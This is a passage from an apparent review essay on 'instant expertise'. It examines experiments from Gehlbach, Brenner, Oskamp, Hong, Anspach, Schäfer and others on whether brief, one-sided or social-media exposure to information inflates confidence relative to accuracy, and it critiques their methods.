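In a laboratory, researchers can assign people at random to read a little, a lot or nothing. If the people who read a little end up the most confident, the reading probably caused their confidence. Most of the experiments in this section use invented or unfamiliar subjects, such as a fictional school or a made-up disease, so that nobody arrives with an opinion or a side to defend. Only some of the tasks have right answers, and researchers can measure calibration only on those.

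### Half the arguments about a school

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans to advise an imaginary school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another one, or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read an article containing three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 people read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate. The researchers did not tell these two groups that anything was missing.

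The people who had read half the arguments felt as well informed as the control group, who had read all of them. They rated whether their information was sufficient, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and their average rating was statistically equivalent to the control group's. They also felt equally competent to decide. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group rated its competence at 0.81, and the two groups that had read half the arguments rated theirs at 0.81 and 0.80.

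An article can be believable and trustworthy even if it leaves out a lot, so these ratings may partly reflect the quality of the writing. But answers to more direct questions were similar. People in every group averaged about two-thirds of the way up the scale when asked whether they understood enough of the key details. They still reported lingering questions, averaging about halfway up that scale, and their curiosity to read a second article averaged 70 out of 100.

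People's advice depended heavily on what they had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. The figure was 33 points higher among people who had read only the arguments for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had read only the arguments against. Each group also expected most other people to agree with its own recommendation.

Gehlbach and colleagues then asked people how confident they were that they had chosen the smartest action. Readers given half the arguments averaged 0.71, and those given all of them averaged 0.65. Some of the first group then read the missing arguments, and their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

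The half-informed groups read articles that were one-sided as well as shorter, so their greater confidence may not have come from knowing less. Three arguments that agree are easier to act on than six that conflict. A further group that read one argument from each side would have separated the two explanations. If that group had been no more confident than the control group, the one-sidedness would have been responsible, not the small amount of information.

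The task also had no correct answer, because the school was fictional, so the experiment did not measure calibration. The 0.71 may have been too high, too low or about right. Someone who has seen three good arguments for merging, and has no reason to suspect that an experimenter removed the arguments against it, is arguably entitled to be surer than someone who has seen both sets. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their readers could not have known what was missing, but reply that people following real disputes often can't either.

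The researchers wrongly expected first impressions to stick, so that people who later read the other half of the arguments would still favour their original choice more than the control group did. Most people did keep their recommendation after reading the second article (64% of those who had started with the case for merging and 68% of those who had started with the case against). But enough switched that 52% of these readers ended up in favour of merging, close to the control group's 55%.

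These people formed an opinion within minutes, on half the arguments, and about a third of them gave it up when they read the rest, although columnists complain that instant experts won't listen. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast this with a well-known 1979 study of attitudes to capital punishment, a subject on which many people already held strong views. They suspect that their own readers changed their minds more easily because they had no prior opinion. Someone who has just met a topic in the news is in the same position, but would have to find the second article, which the experimenters gave to their readers.

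### When readers know that the other side is missing

If people's only mistake is failing to suspect that information is missing, telling them it is missing should correct the mistake. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, repeatedly gave participants this warning. They had 137 students read summaries of six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for trespassing after the representative insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest.

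One group of students, called the jury, read a paragraph of background and both sides' arguments for each case, then voted. The other students read only the background for their first two cases. For the remaining four they also read one side's arguments, the plaintiff's in two cases and the defendant's in two. The missing arguments contained no new facts and were easy to guess from the background. Everyone predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number. Unlike the advice about the school, these predictions could be checked, because the jury's votes were known.

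| What students had read | Average prediction (votes out of 20) | Average width of 90% range | Average error (votes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

Students who had read one side leaned towards it, although they knew the jurors had read both. They also gave narrower ranges than the jury group, which means they were more confident in their estimates. But they were as accurate as the jury group when they had read only the defendant's side, and less accurate when they had read only the plaintiff's.

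The difference in confidence is small, however. One-sided readers gave ranges only 0.7 votes narrower than the jury group's. By a rough calculation, if errors follow a bell curve, someone who misses by four votes on average needs a range about 16 votes wide to be right 90% of the time. Everybody's range was probably much too narrow, and reading only one side made this slightly worse. Students' ranges were only about 0.4 votes narrower when they had read one side's arguments than when they had read none, which is the most relevant comparison for instant expertise. Even that difference may partly reflect practice, because the cases without arguments always came first and these students' ranges narrowed as they went on.

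Brenner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 203 students and videos of actors playing lawyers, who argued for almost four minutes each. The students' predictions leaned further than before towards the side they had heard, but the effect on the ranges was about the same size.

A final experiment helps to explain why students leaned toward the side they had read. Before 149 students made their predictions, the researchers asked half of them whether they expected the unseen side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Among students who weren't asked, those who had read the plaintiff's case predicted about seven more votes for the plaintiff than those who had read the defendant's. Asking the question reduced this difference to less than three. The students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so they had a sensible opinion of it but didn't use it until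 asked. This fits Kahneman's account, in which people build their story from the information in front of them. 60% of the students said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, which is the opposite of what the ranges in the earlier experiments imply.

### How soon people make up their minds

Gehlbach's and Brenner's participants read as much as the experimenters gave them. News readers decide for themselves when they have read enough, and they may stop sooner than they intend to. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies. In one, people looked at up to 40 paintings in a single unfamiliar style and indicated when they knew whether they liked it. They needed 3.5 paintings on average. Other people, who had seen small pictures of all 40 and tried one practice round, predicted they would need about 16.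 A different group tasted an unfamiliar vegetable juice and made up their minds after 1.5 small cups, compared with a prediction of 3.6.

People judged one another just as quickly. For example, participants saw a student receive one low grade after another and indicated when they had seen enough to call her a bad student. Across five kinds of judgment, people expected to wait for 5.3 bad results before judging someone negatively, but waited for only 3.5. They reached positive judgments about as quickly. Participants knew they would have to look at all the paintings or grades no matter when they decided, so boredom does not explain these results.

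A reader might therefore sincerely plan to follow Kazakhstan for a week before forming an opinion, but form one within hours. However, Klein and O'Brien recorded when people made up their minds, not how sure they were, and whether someone likes a juice is a matter of taste, with no wrong answer. A quick decision may also be a good one. Klein and O'Brien cite earlier research in which people who saw photographs of election candidates for a fraction of a second were remarkably good at picking the winners. Their worry is the opposite one, that people pay for information that will not change their minds.

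### A longer file and a wider gap

Some of the oldest evidence comes from a 1965 experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people a case history to read in four parts. It described Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old war veteran who worked for a floral decorator, and covered his current life, his childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and after. According to Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, eight of the readers were clinical psychologists, 18 were psychology graduate students and six were undergraduates. After each part, they answered the same questions about Kidd's personality, choosing from five options and giving the probability that they were right.

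After the first part, participants were 33% confident and 26% correct, slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing. By the end, their confidence had risen to 53%, but they were still only 28% correct. The professionals did not differ significantly from the students in confidence or accuracy.

Oskamp measured the gap between confidence and accuracy that, on the popular account, widens as people learn about a subject. Two features of his experiment complicate the interpretation. His readers answered the same questions four times, and some of their extra confidence may have come from repeating their answers rather than from reading more about Kidd. A comparison group that answered four times without new material would have settled this. The questions may also have been nearly unanswerable from the file. If so, even careful reading would not have raised accuracy.

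Oskamp's findings also fit poorly with the idea of instant expertise, because his readers were fairly well calibrated after the first short instalment and badly calibrated only once they had read the whole file. If the same happened with news, someone who had read one article would be less likely to be overconfident than someone who had followed the story all week.

Later researchers have found similar results. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) report three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. They suggest that people don't allow for how little of the extra information they can use. In a betting experiment described in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names won less money than fans who didn't, but still believed the names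 had helped them.

Other studies have found the reverse. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, as usual, but people with more information gave wider ranges and made better predictions, so they were less overconfident. Those with less information made more extreme predictions and were more certain of them, much as the columnists would expect.

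Brenner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether the new information fits the old. Each instalment of Kidd's life was broadly consistent with the earlier ones, so readers could add it to the picture they already had. In Brenner and colleagues' experiments, the second lawyer contradicted the first. Peterson and Pitz likewise found that people generally gave wider ranges for a baseball team's number of wins after learning something that conflicted with what they already knew, such as that a team with good pitching was poor at hitting. On this view, reading articles that elaborate one account of a crisis should make people more confident, while reading contradictory reports should make them less confident, however many articles they read.

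How researchers ask about confidence may also matter. Peterson and Pitz (1988), in *Confidence, uncertainty, and the use of information*, propose that people set the width of a range by how many different outcomes they can imagine, but judge their confidence in a prediction by whatever they believe makes predictions accurate. New information can suggest more outcomes and also feel like a reason to trust one's judgment. After reading an article, a person could therefore give both a wider range and a higher confidence rating.

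### The beginner's bubble

Oskamp never told his readers whether their answers were right. People who learn a skill by practising usually do find out, which ought to keep their confidence in check. Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) examined how confidence changes early in practice. In four of the six studies, people learned to make judgments from several imperfect clues, for instance by diagnosing "zombie diseases" from patients' symptoms. The diseases were fictitious, so every participant was a beginner. Participants learned after every patient whether they had been right, according to Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), a repost of an essay that Dunning co-wrote.

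Participants were cautious about their first diagnoses, so complete ignorance did not make them overconfident. After only a few patients, however, their confidence rose well ahead of their accuracy, a surge that Sanchez and Dunning named the beginner's bubble. Confidence then levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, which narrowed the gap. Later, confidence started to climb again, so participants did not simply stay humble after the early surge.

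Sanchez and Dunning traced the surge to theories that people invented after their first few cases. The theories were full of mistakes, but people embraced them enthusiastically. A simple calculation illustrates how easily a bad theory can look good at this stage. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a beginner keeps track of eight symptoms that have nothing to do with the illness, each of which occurs in half of all patients. The chance that a particular symptom matches the diagnosis in all of the first three patients (present in those who are ill, absent in those who are healthy) is (1/2)³ = 1/8. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is

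1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 66%

Two out of three beginners would therefore come across a worthless symptom with a perfect record. After ten patients, the chance that any worthless symptom still has a perfect record is below 1%, because coincidental matches rarely continue over that many cases. A beginner who looks for a single telltale symptom will probably find one early, think she has solved the problem, and then have to revise her theory. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people rely too much on small samples, but here the beginner also chooses the theory to fit the sample.

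Early caution followed by a sudden surge in confidence fits the case of a reader who had no view of Kazakhstan in the morning and a firm one by evening. Surveys of financial literacy and scientific knowledge, including one described in the Nautilus article *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, have also linked intermediate knowledge with overconfidence.

Unlike the novice doctors, a news reader isn't told every few minutes whether her latest judgment was correct. Without that feedback, she might form a theory more slowly than they did, or she might form one and keep it because she sees no further cases that could refute it. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Even regular feedback doesn't always prevent overconfidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* cites a 2025 paper by Heck, Benjamin, Simons and Chabris on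 tournament chess players, who remained overconfident despite years of exact, public feedback on their play.

### Five minutes with a symptom sheet

News readers mostly learn by being told or shown things, not by practice. Being shown something can raise confidence even when there is little to learn from it. In experiments described in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people watched a video of a smooth aeroplane landing. An experienced commercial pilot had called the video "useless" as instruction, but watching it made people more confident that they could land a plane themselves. Their ability to do so can hardly have changed, although measuring it would require a plane or a simulator.

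Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, came closer to the experiment that the idea of instant expertise calls for. They compared people who had studied a subject briefly with people who had not studied it at all, and scored both for accuracy. The participants were 86 American undergraduates, whom the researchers assigned at random to three groups:

- 30 students received no medical information.
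- 27 students studied a sheet of diseases and their symptoms for five minutes, then gave it back.
- 29 students had a sheet of this kind in front of them throughout the experiment.

Hong and colleagues call these conditions no knowledge, short knowledge and long knowledge. Every student then diagnosed six imaginary patients with illnesses such as measles, meningitis and mumps. Each case began with a symptom that several illnesses share, such as a fever above 38°C. The student picked one of four illnesses and rated her confidence from 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, to 100%. She diagnosed the patient again after learning of more symptoms, and a third time after learning of still more.

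In a second experiment in the same session, the same students diagnosed six new patients. This time they could stop or learn more about a patient after the first and second diagnoses. If they stopped, the researchers carried their last answer forward. The table gives the calibration gap in percentage points.

| Experiment and stage | No study | Five minutes' study | Sheet throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
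| First experiment, first symptoms | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| First experiment, second symptoms | 14 | 36 | 8 |
| First experiment, third symptoms | 23 | 37 | 3 |
| Second experiment, first diagnosis | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| Second experiment, second diagnosis | 22 | 32 | 13 |
| Second experiment, third diagnosis | 18 | 33 | 12 |

Students who had studied for five minutes were the most overconfident at every stage of both experiments. Overconfidence appeared to grow as students in the first two groups learned more about each patient, as it had for Oskamp's readers, but the differences between stages were not statistically significant.

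It would be easy to read the table as showing that brief study made students much more confident. In the first experiment, after adjusting for differences between students and between cases, Hong and colleagues estimated that the gap was 16 points larger for the five-minute group than for the group that hadn't studied. A gap can grow because confidence rises or because accuracy falls, and the five-minute group was also 9 points less accurate. The remaining 7 points must have come from higher confidence:

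difference in gap = difference in confidence − difference in accuracy

16 = 7 − (−9)

More than half of the extra overconfidence in the first experiment was due to worse diagnoses. The students who had seen the sheet were a little more confident than those who had not, and they were wrong more often.

Reading about symptoms made students less accurate at diagnosis in the first experiment, but in the second the three groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that partial knowledge did more harm when students had to work through all the symptoms than when they were free to stop. But the two experiments were the same up to the first diagnosis, before anyone could choose to stop, and Hong and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy in the first experiment as stable across the stages. If so, freedom to stop can't easily explain why the loss disappeared in the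 second. The loss may have been a chance result in a group of 27 people who diagnosed six patients each.

The second experiment is the better evidence for an effect on confidence. The gap was 12 points larger for the five-minute group than for the group that hadn't studied, and since accuracy did not clearly differ, most of this was presumably extra confidence. However, the same students took part in the same groups, so the experiment is not an independent replication. If the five-minute group happened to contain more self-assured people, they would have inflated the gap both times. The researchers tried to check for this by having students rate their medical knowledge. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly, though the difference came fairly close (p = 0.08). Students also gave these ratings at the end of the session, when the study sheets could already have affected them.

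The five-minute group was also the least likely to seek more information. After the first diagnosis, these students asked for more symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. At the second decision, they asked in 33% of cases, compared with 45% for students who hadn't studied and 61% for students with the sheet. These figures cover 74 of the 86 students. Hong and colleagues conclude that inflated confidence made the students stop looking, which is plausible and would be a serious harm of shallow knowledge. But they compared groups and did not show that the most overconfident individuals were the ones who stopped. It is also unclear whether stopping made the students' diagnoses less accurate, because in the first experiment, where everyone saw all the symptoms, the later symptoms did not significantly improve accuracy.

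A larger problem is that Hong and colleagues treat the third group as well informed, and conclude that overconfidence peaks at a little knowledge and falls again with more. These students did not necessarily know more than the others, because they still had the sheet and could look things up. They were also no more accurate than students who had never seen a sheet, which suggests that it did not help much. Yet they were less confident than students who had given the sheet back, perhaps because they could still see that measles, influenza and several other illnesses can all begin with a fever. Students without the sheet would remember only some of it and might forget the alternatives. If so, the drop in confidence came from still having the sheet, not from studying it for longer. Researchers could test this by giving one group five minutes with the sheet and another group an hour, then taking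 it away from both. Hong and colleagues also describe the third group's sheet as more extensive, so the groups may have differed in what they read as well.

The researchers did not test what students had learned from the sheets or record how often the third group looked at theirs. The sample was small, came from one women's college and its affiliated university, and included 70 women and 16 men. Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses and planned analyses only after collecting the data, which they acknowledge is not preregistration. The results could therefore have influenced which predictions and comparisons they emphasised.

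The confidence ratings may not have been probabilities, either. Students also rated the three illnesses they had not chosen. If they used the same scale, which started at 25%, anyone who rated her chosen illness above 25% gave the four illnesses ratings that added up to more than 100%. In about a third of first-stage diagnoses, students gave another illness the same rating as the one they picked. A student who is 60% sure of measles and 60% sure of influenza is confused about the scale or undecided between the two, so subtracting her accuracy from 60% does not measure her overconfidence well. This casts more doubt on the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy than on the differences between groups, since all three groups used the same scale.

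### From invented diseases to the news

Some commentators have applied these findings to the news. In *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* (2026), a commentary on the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the Learning Scientists write that people who read only headlines become more confident that they understand events while understanding them less. However, the students in those experiments did not read headlines, and the loss of accuracy appeared in only one of the two experiments.

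Invented tasks have two advantages over topics in the news. As with general knowledge questions, people have no side to be loyal to, so overconfidence about zombie diseases is unlikely to be just for show. Researchers can also start everyone at the same level of knowledge, which is nearly impossible with a real crisis that some people have followed for years.

The size of a calibration gap in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size elsewhere, because researchers choose how hard the questions are. Hong and colleagues kept only cases that between 40% and 60% of people in a pilot study had diagnosed correctly. Plous reports that overconfidence is greatest when people do little better than chance. In one experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people who guessed whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia were 68% confident and 53% correct. As accuracy rises towards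 80%, the gap closes, and on still easier questions people often become underconfident. Many claims in the news are easy to judge correctly. For example, a reader who is 90% sure that a government has resigned, after reading it in a reliable article, may be underconfident.

The information in these experiments also differs from ordinary news. Brenner and colleagues deliberately removed one side's arguments, and the symptom sheets did not make anyone better at diagnosis. An ordinary news article usually teaches readers some true things, and if their accuracy on questions about the story rises as fast as their confidence, their calibration gap will not widen. Whether accuracy keeps up depends on the questions. The same article might prepare a reader well for a quiz on what happened in Almaty yesterday but hardly help them forecast who will govern Kazakhstan next month.

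## Experiments with headlines, news feeds and popular articles

Researchers in the United States, Germany and Italy have tested instant expertise more closely by showing people ordinary news, mostly in imitation Facebook feeds, and checking whether their perceived knowledge rose faster than their actual knowledge. They usually asked people to rate what they knew or guess their quiz score, not to give the probability that a particular claim was true. The results therefore concern perceived knowledge and overestimation more than calibration, and they are not all consistent.

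### A quiz on genetically modified food

In 2019 the political scientists Nicolas Anspach, Jay Jennings and Kevin Arceneaux published an experiment that writers often cite as proof that headlines make people overconfident. They recruited 990 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group of 320 read a *Washington Post* article about a poll on the safety of genetically modified food. Another 319 people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with four article previews, including one for the *Post* article. The remaining 351 saw no news.

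Everyone then answered six factual questions about genetically modified food and estimated how many they had got right. The article contained the answers to five of the questions and the preview contained the answers to three. The researchers calculated overestimation, Moore and Healy's term for a person's estimate minus their real score. The table shows the results for a person of average emotional temperament, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

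| Group | Correct answers out of six | Estimate of own score | Overestimation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No news | 1.83 | 2.74 | 0.91 |
| Feed of previews | 2.06 | 2.66 | 0.60 |
| Full article | 3.71 | 3.73 | 0.02 |

The people who had seen no news overestimated themselves the most. Those who had seen the previews scored about a quarter of a question higher but did not think they had done any better. Those who had read the article estimated their scores almost perfectly.

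In the Facebook experiment, people who read only article previews overestimated their scores by 0.6 of a question, and people who read nothing overestimated theirs by about 50% more. The study became known for a different finding. PsyPost's *People who read Facebook article previews think they know more* reported that people who saw the feed were more likely to overestimate their knowledge. Nieman Lab repeated the researchers' own summary, which accurately calls people who read only previews overly confident but leaves out that people who read nothing were more so. Specialists have misdescribed the result too. *Scrolling to wisdom* (Ruzzante, Cevolani and Panizza, 2025) cites the experiment as showing that previews raised perceived knowledge compared with no news at all.

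The popular version has some basis in a finding about temperament. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on their *need for affect*, meaning how much they seek out strong emotions. It made no difference to overestimation among people who had seen no news or had read the article. Among those who had seen the feed, each extra point on the scale went with an extra 0.26 of a question. The effect of the feed on overestimation, compared with no news, was therefore roughly

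effect of feed = −0.31 + 0.26z

where z is a person's need for affect, measured from the average in units of about one standard deviation. The effect reaches zero at z = 1.2. If need for affect follows a bell curve, about one person in eight lies above that point. At the highest score in the sample, people who had seen the feed overestimated themselves by about one question, which is hardly more than the 0.91 for people who had seen nothing. The previews made most people's estimates a little more accurate and failed to help the most emotional readers. Even this difference between temperaments is uncertain, since 0.26 is only twice its standard error.

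The people who read the article estimated their scores almost perfectly, but this result should also be treated with some caution. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests but not on easy ones, and the article made the test easy by supplying most of the answers. The result shows that readers could tell how much of the article they remembered. They might have overestimated themselves as much as anyone if the researchers had asked about plant genetics or food regulation, which a report on an opinion poll hardly covers.

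### Two posts or six

People who follow a story on social media see many posts about it, and each one makes the story more familiar even if it adds no facts. This repetition may make people feel like experts when a single preview would not. In *Illusion of knowledge through Facebook news?*, Schäfer (2020) tested this with 810 German internet users and concluded that seeing many posts on a topic made people feel they knew more without a matching gain in factual knowledge.

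A fuller account appears in a dissertation, Schäfer (2022), in *Mediennutzung und metakognitive Urteile*, which covers 1,604 people and two topics. One was artificial sweeteners. The other was a 2017 German law that obliges social media companies to remove illegal posts. People saw one of four things:

- a feed of ten advertisements and entertaining posts, with nothing on the topic;
- the same feed with two posts about the topic;
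- the same feed with six posts about the topic;
- a full article.

The set of six posts included the two from the smaller set. The other four mentioned the topic without adding relevant facts, for instance by announcing an expert's opinion or a Coca-Cola competition to find alternatives to sweeteners. If people who saw six posts felt they knew more than those who saw the smaller set, the difference should therefore have come from repetition.

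People who saw six posts rated their knowledge of sweeteners 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw none (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.67). For the law, the difference was 0.22 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.14). Two posts had no clear effect on either topic. But six posts did not raise perceived knowledge significantly more than two, so the experiment does not show that repetition caused the increase.

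The claim that people felt more informed without learning anything is also less certain than it sounds. On average, people who saw six posts answered 0.20 more of the five test questions correctly on sweeteners and 0.23 more on the law. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but pooling the two topics gives a gain of about 0.21 questions (interval 0.03 to 0.40). The same rough calculation gives a rise in perceived knowledge of 0.29 points (interval 0.07 to 0.50). People most likely learned a little from the posts and felt a little better informed.

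The full articles taught people much more, raising scores by 0.59 questions on sweeteners and 1.13 on the law. Perceived knowledge of the law rose by 0.71 points, but the 0.28-point rise for sweeteners could have been due to chance. Schäfer suggests that the article on sweeteners made people hesitate because it discussed inconclusive research on health risks. This would fit the finding that people become less sure when new information conflicts with information they already have.

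Whether news changes people's perceived knowledge of a subject may depend on how much they have already heard about it. In a pilot study with 293 people, Schäfer used posts about the labour and family policies of the AfD, a German party, which few people knew in detail. Average self-ratings rose from 2.2 on the seven-point scale with no relevant posts to 3.3 with five, and test scores rose as well. In a second pilot, 111 students saw news about the refugee agreement between the European Union and Turkey. Those who read an article scored 5.4 out of seven on the test, compared with 2.8 for those who saw nothing relevant, but the two groups rated their knowledge almost equally, at 4.0 and 3.8. These groups had only 15 and 13 people. Schäfer suspects the students had heard so much about refugees that they had already decided how much they knew. If that is right, perceived knowledge should change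 most on subjects people have only just met, which is the situation the label "instant expert" describes.

Schäfer also examined attitude strength, measured as how far a person's opinion was from the middle of the scale. People who felt they knew more held stronger attitudes on both topics and were more willing to join a discussion. For sweeteners, a statistical model linked six posts to higher perceived knowledge, and higher perceived knowledge to stronger attitudes. Only the first link is experimental, because Schäfer did not randomly assign people to feel knowledgeable. Those who already cared about sweeteners may have had both stronger opinions and a higher view of their own knowledge. People who felt knowledgeable were no less likely to read a further article, whereas the overconfident students in Hong and colleagues' experiments stopped asking for symptoms.

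### Topics in the feed and topics outside it

Ruzzante and colleagues measured people both before and after they saw the news, whereas Anspach's team and Schäfer measured them only afterwards. The Ruzzante study is a *registered report*, meaning that a journal's reviewers approved the design and analysis before the researchers collected any data, so a null result was as publishable as a positive one.

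Researchers asked 828 Italians how much they knew about six topics, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything). The topics were feline immunodeficiency, the novel *I Promessi Sposi*, anti-anxiety drugs, evolution, abortion and climate change. Two weeks later, each person scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with posts about two of the six, then rated their knowledge of all six topics again. People could react to the posts and comment on them, but could not open the articles.

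Perceived knowledge of the topics in the feed went up significantly (p = 0.017). A study that had measured only those topics would probably have concluded that scrolling makes people feel informed. But ratings of most of the other topics went up too, so the researchers compared the two changes:

effect of feed = change for topics in the feed − change for topics outside it

The effect was 0.73 points out of 100, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The researchers suspect the first questionnaire caused the general rise by making people notice the topics over the next two weeks or look them up.

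The 95% confidence interval for this null result runs from about −0.4 to 1.8, so an effect of more than two points is unlikely. Schäfer's rise of 0.36 on a seven-point scale would be about six points on a 100-point scale, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

One reason for the difference may be inattention. Many participants failed Ruzzante and colleagues' attention checks, and people who didn't read the posts wouldn't feel better informed by them. But people also scroll inattentively at home, so if passive scrolling doesn't affect perceived knowledge, that result still applies to how they ordinarily encounter news. The topics are a more serious limitation. Italians study evolution and *I Promessi Sposi* at school and have heard about abortion and climate change for years, so eight more posts were unlikely to change how much they thought they knew,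 as with Schäfer's students and the refugee agreement. The experiment provides little evidence about how posts affect perceived knowledge of unfamiliar topics, such as a crisis in a country the reader had never thought about.

### Subtracting a test score from a self-rating

Ruzzante and colleagues also found a general illusion of knowledge, whether or not people had seen a topic in the feed. They calculated it by turning the self-rating and the test score into numbers between 0 and 1 and subtracting:

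illusion = self-rating − share of test questions answered correctly

Someone who rates her knowledge at 50 out of 100 and answers five of ten questions correctly has an illusion score of zero. The median score was well above zero overall, meaning that people typically overestimated their knowledge, but they underestimated their knowledge of anti-anxiety drugs and feline immunodeficiency.

This measure is doubtful because self-ratings and test scores have no common unit. Suppose a woman rates her knowledge at 60 out of 100. If she gets eight of ten easy questions right, she underestimates herself by 0.2, but if the questions are harder and she gets only four right, she overestimates herself by 0.2 with the same knowledge. The reversed result for anti-anxiety drugs may mean that people are modest about medicine, as the researchers suggest, or that the ten statements on this topic were easier.

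Another problem is that the index depends partly on people's willingness to guess. For each statement, participants could answer "true", "false" or "I don't know". Someone who knows nothing about feline immunodeficiency and rates their knowledge at zero will score about 50% if they guess every time, which makes them look far too modest. If they tick "I don't know" every time, they will score zero and look perfectly accurate.

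Schäfer criticises difference scores for other reasons. Both the self-rating and the test contain measurement error, and subtraction removes what they have in common while keeping the errors. If the two measures vary equally and have the same reliability r (the share of their variation that isn't noise), and the correlation between them is c, the reliability of the difference is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

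If self-ratings and scores each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.6. Noise then accounts for 40% of the variation in the difference, compared with 20% in each original measure. A difference also groups together people who have little in common. Someone who rates herself at 0.9 and scores 0.7 gets the same illusion score as someone who rates herself at 0.3 and scores 0.1, but the first person knows a great deal about the subject.

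Anspach's team avoided the problem of units by asking people to estimate their score on the same six questions, so that both numbers were counts of correct answers. This made the result narrower, because a person can judge their quiz score accurately and still overrate their grasp of the whole subject. Researchers interested in the whole subject would do better to report the self-rating and the test score separately, and to compare how each changes between groups who took the same test. The null effect of the feed on perceived knowledge comes from a comparison of this kind, so these objections do not undermine it. They do weaken the finding that most people overrate their knowledge of climate change.

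### Four days on Instagram

An imitation feed lasts a few minutes, and the participants know it is part of a study. Frauhammer and Dreston (2024), in *Informal Learning Processes on Social Media*, registered a plan to study people on their own phones for four days. Some participants followed an Instagram channel that posted facts about the deep sea, and others received the same facts on the same days in an email newsletter. A third group followed an Instagram channel that also asked two questions a day, such as which fact had surprised them most. Everyone took a 12-question test before and after, and rated how well they knew the subject. The deep sea is a good choice because most people have read little about it and few have a position on it to defend.

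The dissertation *How Do We Know What We Know?* reports a study that aimed for 1,000 participants. People who followed a plain Instagram channel learned less than those who received a newsletter, and they also felt they knew less. The popular description of instant expert syndrome implies that they would have felt just as well informed.

The daily questions raised learning on Instagram to the level of the newsletter, but perceived knowledge did not rise enough to match, so people in this group had learned more than they realised. Self-ratings of knowledge can therefore be too low as well as too high. The researchers planned to exclude incomplete responses and inattentive participants. The remaining participants may have been unusually diligent, so perceived knowledge might match learning less closely in the general public.

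Researchers commonly believe that using social media makes people feel more knowledgeable about politics without making them so. Dreston and Neubaum (2025) start from this premise in *Navigating Social Media News Use*, and surveys have often found the same pattern. A larger field experiment casts doubt on the second half of the premise. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks and to turn on notifications. Following news accounts increased people's knowledge and made their beliefs more accurate.

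How knowledgeable people feel depends on more than what they have learned. In another experiment in *How Do We Know What We Know?*, people felt more knowledgeable after seeing social media posts that agreed with their opinion than after seeing posts that disagreed. The dissertation's explanation is that posts people agree with are easier to read. A feed that mostly matches its user's views could therefore make the user feel better informed than an equally informative mix of views would.

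Reading other people's comments can both raise and lower a reader's perceived knowledge. *The double edged sword of online deliberation* (Schäfer, 2022) reports two experiments, with 368 and 854 people, in which some online comments offered evidence and others only opinions. Comments with evidence taught readers facts, which raised their perceived knowledge. These comments also made the commenters look well informed, and readers who compared themselves with them felt they knew less. Someone who reads a preview without comments cannot make this comparison.

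### Articles that are easy to read

Popular articles are easier to read than specialist ones, and readers may take this as a sign that they can judge the subject for themselves. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues call this the *easiness effect*. In a 2017 study, they gave laypeople real articles about science, some written for the public and some for experts. People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their judgments of those claims. The researchers concluded that popular science leads people to underrate how much they depend on experts.

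This is closer than perceived knowledge to the complaint about instant experts, which is that they feel entitled to overrule specialists. But a comparison between two kinds of article can't show whether the popular ones raised people's confidence or the technical ones lowered it, and someone who can't follow an article is right to be unsure of its claims. Real articles for the public also differ from those for experts in more than vocabulary, since specialists tend to add caveats. Scharrer and colleagues had addressed this in experiments published in 2012, which varied the difficulty of the texts and found a similar effect. Agreeing more with popular articles isn't necessarily a mistake, because many of their claims are true. To show overconfidence, the researchers would have needed to include false claims and check whether people became surer of those too.

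Weber and Koehler (2017), in *Illusions of Knowledge*, expected easy wording to have the same kind of effect on political news. They showed 82 Germans one of two versions of an article about a European Central Bank intervention in Greece during the eurozone crisis. The difficult version used abbreviations and technical terms, such as "T-bills" instead of "short-term government bonds". Readers found the easy version easier, but they scored about the same on six factual questions whichever version they had read, so any difference in perceived knowledge would have come from the wording alone.

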